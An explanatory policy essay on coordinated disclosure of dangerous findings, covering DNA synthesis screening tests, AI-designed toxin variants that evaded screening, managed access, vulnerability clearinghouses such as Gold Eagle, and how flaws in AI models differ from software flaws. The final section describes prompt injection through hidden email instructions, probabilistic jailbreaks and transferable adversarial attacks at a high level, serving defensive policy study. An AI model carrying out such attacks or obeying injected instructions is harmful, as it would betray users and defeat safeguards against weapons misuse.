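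*Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) tested whether suppliers would ship such fragments anyway. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and in some cases pieces of the gene for ricin, a poison. They placed the orders in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). They used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and had the DNA sent to the office of a non-profit with no laboratory.

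Law enforcement knew about the test in advance, and the team ordered only from companies in countries that US officials had approved. Every piece was legal to own. The researchers never assembled the real sequences, and instead practised on harmless equivalents to check that the pieces would have fitted together. They disguised the orders, but a supplier following the official screening guidance of the time should still have recognised what was being ordered.

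Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments. One of those 36 noticed the ricin and asked for proof that the customer had authorisation, but it then shipped the influenza fragments without comment. Several weeks after law enforcement was supposed to have discussed the results with the suppliers, the team tried eight American companies outside the IGSC again, this time without any disguise, and all eight shipped.

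Most suppliers let the orders through, but the test can't show whether they failed to recognise the sequences, which is a technical problem, or recognised them and shipped anyway, which is a commercial or legal one. Several IGSC members contacted the team to say they had spotted the sequences and shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. Some said that holding up legal orders to ask for authorisation would drive customers to a less careful competitor.

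The consortium also objected in public. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that 12 of the companies were IGSC members and summarises the IGSC's 2024 reply. The IGSC called the study misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and said its members had screened both the customer and the sequences correctly. Shipping to a known MIT laboratory would be much more reasonable, but the IGSC's account is hard to reconcile with the use of a pseudonym and a non-profit that did only desk work. Even if every member followed the consortium's protocol, it didn't keep the fragments from a customer with no laboratory.

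A test that both sides agreed on beforehand would be harder to dispute. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US non-profit, planned one for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design that uses different kinds of customers and sequences, with suppliers and law enforcement helping to decide what to test. However, consulting companies in advance could give them time to prepare.

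Edison and colleagues followed a cybersecurity norm when they disclosed their results. They told the suppliers privately, pointed them to a free screening system that could catch every trick they had used, and waited more than 90 days before going public. The system comes from SecureDNA, a foundation that Esvelt helped to found, so he has a stake in its adoption, though not an obvious commercial one. A supplier could install the software during those 90 days, but the supplier couldn't stop competitors from selling to the customers it turned away.

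Only governments could solve that problem, and the researchers argued that getting them to act required open discussion. Their best evidence is from France, which regulates some longer fragments. The researchers say that after the rule became widely known in 2024, suppliers serving French researchers adopted screening tools that they had previously been offered for free and declined. This is the researchers' own account of a single country, but it fits with the suppliers' complaints about competition.

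The case for publishing is decent, but attackers can read the paper before the problem is fixed. A software vendor can close a hole by the agreed date, whereas a legislature may take years. The article limits the damage somewhat by reporting totals instead of naming the companies that shipped. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) make this kind of vagueness an explicit goal in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, an organisation that supports work on DNA security. They want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through, although this means honest customers can't tell either.

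### What happens to a suspicious order

A supplier that spots a worrying order also has a finding to report. Under the IGSC's original protocol, software compares each order with databases of known sequences, and a human expert reviews any match to a pathogen or toxin. The expert can accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. Customers who want a regulated sequence must explain what it is for, and members keep their screening records for at least eight years.

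If those checks don't settle the matter, the company can report it to the authorities. Under federal guidance in place since 2010, US suppliers should contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. A companion guide from 2023 gives examples of when to call the FBI and when to call the Department of Commerce, which administers many export controls. These were recommendations, so a supplier could cancel the order and tell no one. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find it hard to report a customer, because customers trust them with valuable designs.

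Suppliers have trouble judging customers as well as reporting them. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that companies don't want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised buyers, but that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. Each company also sees only its own orders. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a "DNA Agent Clearinghouse" that would investigate matches, look for related orders at other suppliers, and alert the vendor and the police. Two decades later, IGSC members told Edison and colleagues that they still had no way to detect an order split between companies.

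Edison and colleagues propose something similar in stages. Researchers would first register the regulated fragments they need on a government website. Suppliers could then check a digital certificate automatically, and an international system would eventually track fragments ordered from different companies. That system would need broad membership to work. The team reports that Chinese suppliers, which the test left out, make up an estimated 40% of the world market.

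### US screening rules in late 2026

For most of 2026, US researchers couldn't be sure which screening rules applied to them. The Biden administration had planned to require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that said they screened orders. President Trump rescinded that framework in May 2025 and ordered a replacement by August. When Epstein and colleagues published their history in June 2026, the replacement still hadn't appeared, and some researchers disagreed about whether the older voluntary guidance was in force.

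The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes its terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who violates it can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

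The new policy also requires operators of verified screening systems to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report any concerns they can't resolve. This gives the supplier, which could lose the customer, less say over whether an order is reported. It could also help the authorities notice an order split between suppliers, if the pieces are flagged and someone compares the reports. NIST will standardise the deadlines and procedures for reporting.

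The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a later administration could change it. 王 (2026) collected specialists' reactions in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its wording vague and its minimum length for screening too generous.

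Suppliers themselves want the law to go further. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that firms that skip screening may win the orders that careful firms turn down. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own version, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass a law early in its next term.

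Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that US screening rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to American customers. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. Established suppliers have commercial reasons to favour rules that small rivals would struggle to afford, but they may still be right about the danger.

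### Microsoft's confidential repair

Mandatory screening only helps if the software recognises dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design. With David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for such work, they used AI to alter the sequence of the toxin ricin in ways that might preserve its function, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. They submitted the altered sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed screening. At the workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

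Horvitz and Wittmann then organised a confidential repair modelled on how CERT/CC and similar bodies handle software flaws. According to Epstein and colleagues, the team that published the results included people from two DNA suppliers (Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies) and three organisations that work on screening technology (Raytheon BBN, Battelle and Aclid). The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that offers free screening software, also took part. An earlier report on the repair, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, calls it a "multistakeholder, cross-sector effort".

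Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in Science in October 2025, two years after the workshop. They had used freely available AI tools to design variants of known dangerous proteins. They ran these variants, more than 75,000 according to heise online's *Study*, through four screening systems. Thousands went undetected at first. The updated software missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work like the original protein.

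The team did all of this on computers and never made the proteins, so the results measure how well software recognises suspicious designs, and nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic. The 3% also isn't the chance that an attack would succeed, because an attacker who got a sequence past the software would still have to make a protein that worked. But an attacker could try many variants, and the 3% that the software misses may leave plenty to choose from.

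Another limit is that the repair only improved detection of altered versions of proteins that specialists already know are dangerous. A commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, saw a harder task ahead in predicting which entirely new proteins might be harmful. Screeners can't compare an order with a protein that nobody has catalogued.

Still, this is the closest that biology has come to fixing a flaw before publishing it. The small group of organisations that could repair the software learned of the problem before the public did, and the updates reached users before the paper came out. Even after the repair, releasing the collection of variants and the code for producing them could help someone search for sequences that still get through, or attack a supplier that hadn't installed the update.

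### Managed access at IBBIS

Science agreed to publish the paper without this material, and the team gave the material to IBBIS to distribute under managed access. A company and a non-profit set up this mechanism for a single study, thirteen years after NSABB had asked the US government for one. Horvitz described how the mechanism works in a post accompanying the paper.

IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software that generates the variants. Applicants give their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant project. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and sharing the material indefinitely.

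The restrictions have no fixed end date. IBBIS can lift them when it judges that the information no longer needs protection, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer do the job. Leaving the date open makes sense because better screening might make the material harmless, and nobody can predict when that will happen. But a custodian may be blamed for what follows if it releases something too early, while few people will notice if it waits too long. A required review every few years would help correct for this.

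Critics of managed access worry that it slows down defenders. In this case, the delay was fairly small for the companies that took part in the repair, since they received what they needed before publication. It is greater for those outside the group, such as a new screening company or an academic who wants to check the results, because they must apply and wait. Meanwhile, an attacker with enough skill could use the same free AI tools to make new variants without asking anyone. Managed access therefore makes misuse harder, but it can't keep the method secret forever.

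With H5N1, the delay could have done much more harm. Laboratories in countries where the virus was circulating might have needed the mutations to recognise a dangerous sample, and some would have had little experience applying to an American committee. NSABB's majority had good reason to worry about this. A workable system would have needed to approve such laboratories in advance so that they could read a new finding within hours.

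Managed access also gives a few people a lot of power over who may do research. The 12–6 vote on Fouchier's paper suggests that another set of experts could easily have reached a different decision. In the Microsoft case, IBBIS helped with the repair and now decides who can see the evidence, including researchers who might want to show that the repair works less well than its developers believe. There is no sign that IBBIS has misused this position, but rejected applicants should be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the study. IBBIS could also publish how many people apply, how long they wait and why it refuses some of them.

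Even with these drawbacks, managed access seems better than the choice NSABB faced in 2012. It suits material that a defined group can use for defence and that would clearly help an attacker, such as the Microsoft variants. It works less well when thousands of people need the information quickly, or when the finding is simple enough to pass on in a sentence. Once someone has told a reporter that most suppliers will ship pieces of a regulated virus, for example, a committee can no longer control who knows it.

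## Can a government be a neutral recipient?

NSABB asked the US government to build a system for sharing dangerous findings, and the new DNA screening policy sends flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Governments are obvious recipients because they can get a hospital or a power company to take a warning seriously, and they don't depend on donations. But unlike a body such as IBBIS, a government can also punish the person who reported a finding, or keep a software flaw secret so that its own hackers can use it. A finder therefore needs to know which part of the government will receive her report, and what else that part does.

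### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences for the mistakes they reported. The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. The FAA still pays for most of it.

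Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back and keep no copy. Before a report enters the public database, they also remove other details that could identify someone. NASA has received more than two million reports, recently about 100,000 a year, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

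Pilots also have a selfish reason to file. Under the FAA's Advisory Circular 00-46, a pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by using the stamped strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it. The FAA can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't apply if the pilot broke the rule deliberately, if the event revealed a lack of competence, or if the FAA has found another violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. A federal regulation also forbids the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement.

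The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of these to investigators with the names attached, so a pilot should know whether an event counts as either before reporting it.

When a report points to a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can remove it. If several crews mistook a taxiway for a runway, for example, NASA would tell the airport and the FAA. It can't make them act, though, and a warning can sit in the database without much effect. In November 2018, soon after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, a US captain told ASRS that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The Dallas Morning News brought that report and several others to wide attention the following March, after a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia. A complaint about a manual doesn't prove a design fault, but this one should have received attention sooner.

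The data are also biased, as NASA warns. A pilot has more reason to file a report if she thinks a controller noticed her mistake. The number of reports is best read as a minimum for how often a problem occurs, and a rise may mean that the problem has become more common or only that more people are reporting it.

NASA can publish nearly everything it learns from aviation safety reports once it has removed the names, because knowing that a taxiway is confusing is of little use to an attacker. Removing the finder's name from a report of a software flaw protects the finder but doesn't make the report any less useful to an attacker.

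### When the recipient also attacks

US intelligence agencies and police sometimes break into computers through flaws that the vendor doesn't know about. When an agency finds or buys such a flaw, it can tell the vendor, which makes everyone who uses the product safer, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House published the current VEP charter in November 2017.

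Ten departments and agencies sit on the board that decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. They include Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security, which mostly have reasons to want flaws fixed, and the CIA, the Justice Department and the Defense Department, which also have reasons to want them kept secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and also protects American ones, provides the secretariat. After an agency submits a flaw, the others have five business days to say whether they have a stake in it. The board votes if its members can't agree, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

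Under the charter, members are supposed to consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these defensive concerns against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work and whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. They also consider the effect on American companies and on relations with allies. These criteria are sensible but leave a large gap, because if an agency bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, the agreement can restrict what the government may disclose.

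It is hard to tell how the board applies them. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure doesn't show how serious the rest were. The first official count under the VEP covered 2023, when the government disclosed 39 flaws. The board had reviewed ten of those in earlier years and decided to keep them secret. The count didn't include how many flaws the government kept secret in 2023, so outsiders can't calculate the proportion it disclosed.

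The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on how often someone else finds the same one. If that is rare, secrecy does little harm. A 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined a private collection of about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, published the same year by Herr, Schneier and Morris, used public records and put the figure at 15% to 20%. The samples differ, so both estimates could be right, but both predate AI tools that can search for flaws at scale. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on a large share of the world's web servers, repaired two critical flaws. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, a researcher had found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz had independently found both.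 One case can't establish a rate, but if many people are running similar models over the same code, a government should expect its flaws to stay secret for less time than they did in 2017.

Flaws that a government keeps secret can also leak. According to the Washington Post, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. Many organisations still hadn't installed the patch in May, when criminals used the tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

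The VEP mainly concerns flaws that the government finds or buys. An outside researcher who reports a flaw for repair will want to know whether it could go through the same process. Under CISA's template for federal agencies' disclosure policies, agencies promise to use what researchers submit "for defensive purposes only". That is the right promise, but researchers have to trust the agencies to keep it.

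### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Few vendors can write and test a patch in two days, so many of the flaws will still be unpatched when the ministry receives the reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a 24-hour deadline, but companies have to report a vulnerability only if attackers are already exploiting it.

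Under the Chinese rule, researchers also generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. In many cases that would rule out reporting to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC. The ministry has shown that it expects to be told early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, one of the most serious software flaws of the decade, and correctly reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected code. The following month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from its information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

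China says the rule is meant to get flaws fixed quickly, make suppliers responsible for them, and stop people from selling or exaggerating them. Parts of the rule fit that aim, such as the requirements that suppliers check reports, fix their products and tell users how to protect themselves. Many Western researchers would like to see these requirements in their own countries' laws.

The concern is that Chinese intelligence can also see the reports. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares them with China's national response team, whose partners include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. This is good evidence that the service has access to the reports, but weaker evidence that it has used any particular one. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital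 Defense Report* said that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that the rule was a likely reason. The timing fits, but those hackers were skilled before 2021 and could have found or bought more flaws without the rule.

Whatever the answer, a foreign vendor must report an unfixed flaw that also affects its customers elsewhere, and it cannot check who reads the report.

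### Gold Eagle

In 2026 the US government set out to collect flaws on a much larger scale, because AI tools were finding them faster than people could sort them. Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly uncovered 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month of testing (TechTarget, *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on 14 July as Gold Eagle.

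The order directs the clearinghouse to stop different groups from scanning the same software, find and validate flaws, and coordinate repairs and patch distribution. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. At launch, the administration hadn't specified who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

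An executive order can't supply new money or protect a company from a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse funds in its 2027 budget. The legal protections come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, protects companies that share threat information from liability and limits antitrust and regulatory action against them. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that Congress had authorised those protections only through 30 September 2026. A senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". A company also has to work out whether the Act covers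 what it wants to share, and the Mondaq briefing advises asking a lawyer.

### Where a report goes

Gold Eagle was built around VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to run its cases. In both published accounts of how it works, software sorts the reports first and people see those that remain, but the accounts differ on where the sorting happens. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in reports and rank them using automation and AI, and that CERT/CC would then receive the ones that might need coordinated disclosure. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA describes Gold Eagle as a filter in front of VINCE that validates reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then become cases in VINCE.

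Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. But organisations have to apply to join Gold Eagle itself, which wasn't open for public use when the law firm McDonald Hopkins described it in *Gold Eagle Initiative*. Small organisations may get its warnings second-hand. For example, water utilities can get them from WaterISAC, their industry's information-sharing centre, which takes part in Gold Eagle and will pass on what is relevant, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

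CISA had paid for VINCE while Carnegie Mellon hosted it, but CISA hosts and manages the replacement, VINCE-NT, itself. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that VINCE-NT went live on 17 September and that CISA planned to move active cases there within weeks. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people can still use the old portal, but anyone who wants CISA to act must use the new one after 17 November.

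This may change less than it seems to, since CERT/CC already shared some findings with its government sponsors before publication. But a finder who trusted a university more than a federal agency could previously reach both through one form, and now has to choose between them.

### Critics and replies

Some security specialists see no need for Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing a great job. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have launched their own coordination projects. Stamos also said that Congress gave the government's part of this work to CISA and that the administration should restaff CISA instead of building something new. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that CISA has lost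 more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, which has also proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's programmes.

Few specialists defend the Treasury's leading role. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, objected that researchers and vendors have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". CISA replied that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse supplements existing work instead of replacing it.

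Moussouris also doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and warns that reports could wait weeks or months. Others think that sorting reports was never the main difficulty. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs notes that federal agencies already miss deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to use, and a better list won't give them more engineers. An administration official partly answered this concern by telling The Record that government and industry engineers would help to write fixes as well as rank flaws. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay of CISA says that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". If he is right, a good ranking would save a great deal of work, but a bad one would lead defenders to ignore flaws that matter.

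The most serious objection is that the reported flaws could be stolen. A single store of unfixed flaws in important software would be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than almost anything held by an individual vendor. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot", and the Congressional Research Service raises a similar concern about concentrating sensitive data in federal systems. The NSA is better at keeping secrets than most agencies, and it still lost control of EternalBlue. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system for distributing flaws without leaks. They could reduce the risk by deleting technical details once a vendor confirms receipt, or by leaving the details with the vendor and storing only a record that the flaw exists.

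### Does it take flaws in AI systems?

Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds, which are mostly ordinary mistakes in ordinary software, but its name and publicity can give the impression that it handles flaws in AI models. The executive order refers only to "software vulnerabilities", and CISA's description refers to "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". The Congressional Research Service's summary says the clearinghouse centralises information on "AI-related vulnerabilities", which could include flaws in AI models, but the order doesn't mention them.

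CISA would presumably accept a report of a bug in the web server behind a chatbot, because that is an ordinary software flaw. It is much less clear whether it would accept a report of a jailbreak. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a legal definition of "security vulnerability" that covers any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. One could argue that a model's refusal to help with a weapon is a security control and that a jailbreak defeats it. But the same law ties CISA's authority to critical infrastructure, which may not include a consumer chatbot. CISA also says that VINCE-NT is for flaws that may receive a CVE number.

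CERT/CC accepted reports of two jailbreaks in 2025 and warned seven companies about them, so a finder could still try CERT/CC directly. When Gold Eagle launched, neither the White House nor CISA promised that it would also accept jailbreak reports and warn companies.

### Results so far

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle was already taking in and prioritising flaws. In August, Moussouris urged the government to establish a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Gazlay said in late October that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Neither the White House nor Gazlay said how many flaws had been fixed or how long a report takes to reach a vendor, so three months after launch the public had little evidence by which to judge the programme.

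A national clearinghouse might be expected to lead a job like the PHP repair in October. According to MeriTalk, PHP's own maintainers led the fixes, and OpenAI says that its Patch the Planet initiative helped to coordinate the response over two months. OpenAI and its partners brought in several government bodies, including CISA and the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's account doesn't mention Gold Eagle, which may still have helped. The description of the coordination comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its models do more good than harm.

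The Super Intelligence Force adds to the confusion about whom to contact. President Trump announced it in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found CISA "nowhere to be seen" in the plan.

### Which roles to keep apart

Pilots use ASRS even though the FAA pays for it, so a recipient can take a regulator's money without losing the trust of the people that regulator oversees. That trust depends on the FAA being unable to see who filed a report or use the report against them. Gold Eagle gives AI developers less assurance. The administration that invites their voluntary reports had forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline a month earlier, and a developer might reasonably wonder whether a candid report could lead to another such order.

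The recipient of reports about dangerous flaws should also be separate from agencies that break into computers. The US arrangement is better than China's in this respect, because no general rule makes vendors report every unfixed flaw to the government, and CERT/CC remains an alternative. But the order gives the NSA a consulting role in the clearinghouse without specifying what the NSA may do with the reports. Neither the order nor the launch statement repeats CISA's promise to use reports only for defense. The order also states that it creates no right enforceable against the government, and a later president could revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's main order on AI.

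A law would be a stronger guarantee. It could forbid the use of submitted flaws for hacking, keep them out of the VEP, and require the recipient to publish how many reports it shared with intelligence agencies. Isolating the recipient completely from the NSA would be a mistake, because the NSA knows which products foreign hackers are attacking, and the recipient needs that information to decide what to fix first. The NSA could share it without seeing any unfixed flaws in return.

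## How do flaws in AI systems differ from flaws in software?

CERT/CC developed its procedure for flaws like the one in the invented image library. The mistake is in a few lines of code, anyone with the right file can trigger it, and installing the new version removes it. AI products also have many such flaws in the software around the model. A flaw in the model itself is often different, and a coordinator that treats it as a coding mistake may ask for the wrong evidence, warn too few companies or publish too early.

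Flaws in AI systems can be defined in the same way as flaws in software, but reports of them are harder to act on. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), an early attempt to apply disclosure practice to machine learning, uses CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which easily covers jailbreaks.

### Finding the fault

Security professionals expect a flaw to be in a specific place in the code. According to *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a software flaw is usually a programmer's mistake that a fairly simple, local change to the code will correct.

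A flaw in a language model can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called *weights*, which training adjusts together. Whether the model answers a cleverly worded request may depend on many of them. CERT/CC notes that analysts can find it hard to instrument AI systems for testing, because even the developers often can't see how the systems work.

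Suppose an AI assistant reads a user's email, and an attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions that the assistant obeys. This is called *prompt injection*. Conventional software can usually keep commands separate from data, but Cisco points out that AI systems generally don't. The assistant receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text. The model's developer could train it to be more suspicious, and the company that built the assistant could limit what it does after reading outside mail. Each could reasonably say that the other is responsible for the flaw. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) lists unclear ownership among the reasons AI security needs its own reporting arrangements, including an independent third party.

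A flaw in an AI model may also come from the method used to train it. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* explores how CVE numbers could hypothetically be assigned to machine-learning flaws, and considers both trained models and the algorithms behind them. If the training method causes the flaw, a replacement model trained the same way could have it too.

### Getting it to happen again

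Each time CERT/CC's analysts open the researcher's image file, the library normally fails in the same way. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a dangerous answer on the next.

Suppose a jailbreak works 3% of the time. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing only refusals, and might close the report in good faith. The developer would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker with a simple script could run that many attempts in minutes.

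The finder may not know the rate precisely either. If she saw three successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, would require flaws to meet thresholds of statistical validity. A threshold saves developers from investigating every odd answer, but different flaws need different thresholds. A rate of one in a thousand is good for wrong film recommendations but too high for usable weapons instructions.

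The report also has to identify the version of the system that was tested. A company can update the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so Longpre and Appel ask for timestamps as well as steps to reproduce the flaw. The same model can also behave differently in different settings. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which people can use with or without extended thinking and inside other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor.

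A report that someone else can check would include the exact prompts, the earlier conversation, the settings, any tools the model could use, and the number of attempts and successes. It should also explain what the finder counted as a success, because a chatbot can agree to help with a weapon and then give useless instructions.

### Which products have it

In 2023 Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that an attack developed on some AI models can work on others. They used an automated search to find strings of text that made small, openly available models comply with harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they had never seen. The strings worked for up to 87.9% of the test requests on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. One explanation they offered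 for the high figures on OpenAI's models was that a model used in the search had learned from ChatGPT's answers. They warned the companies before publishing.

Those models are out of date, and the percentages aren't evidence about today's. But jailbreaks can still transfer between models, as the two that CERT/CC handled in 2025 showed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that a recent universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks. This shows that a strong model can still have a universal jailbreak, but not that the same wording works on other models. Two of the four models tested in the research they describe resisted, so a finder can't assume that a technique that defeats one developer's safeguards will defeat every developer's.

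A flaw also spreads when other companies build on the same model. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, says that people who report a flaw in one model don't check for it across all the other vendors and integrators. They often can't, because companies don't tell the public which models their products use.

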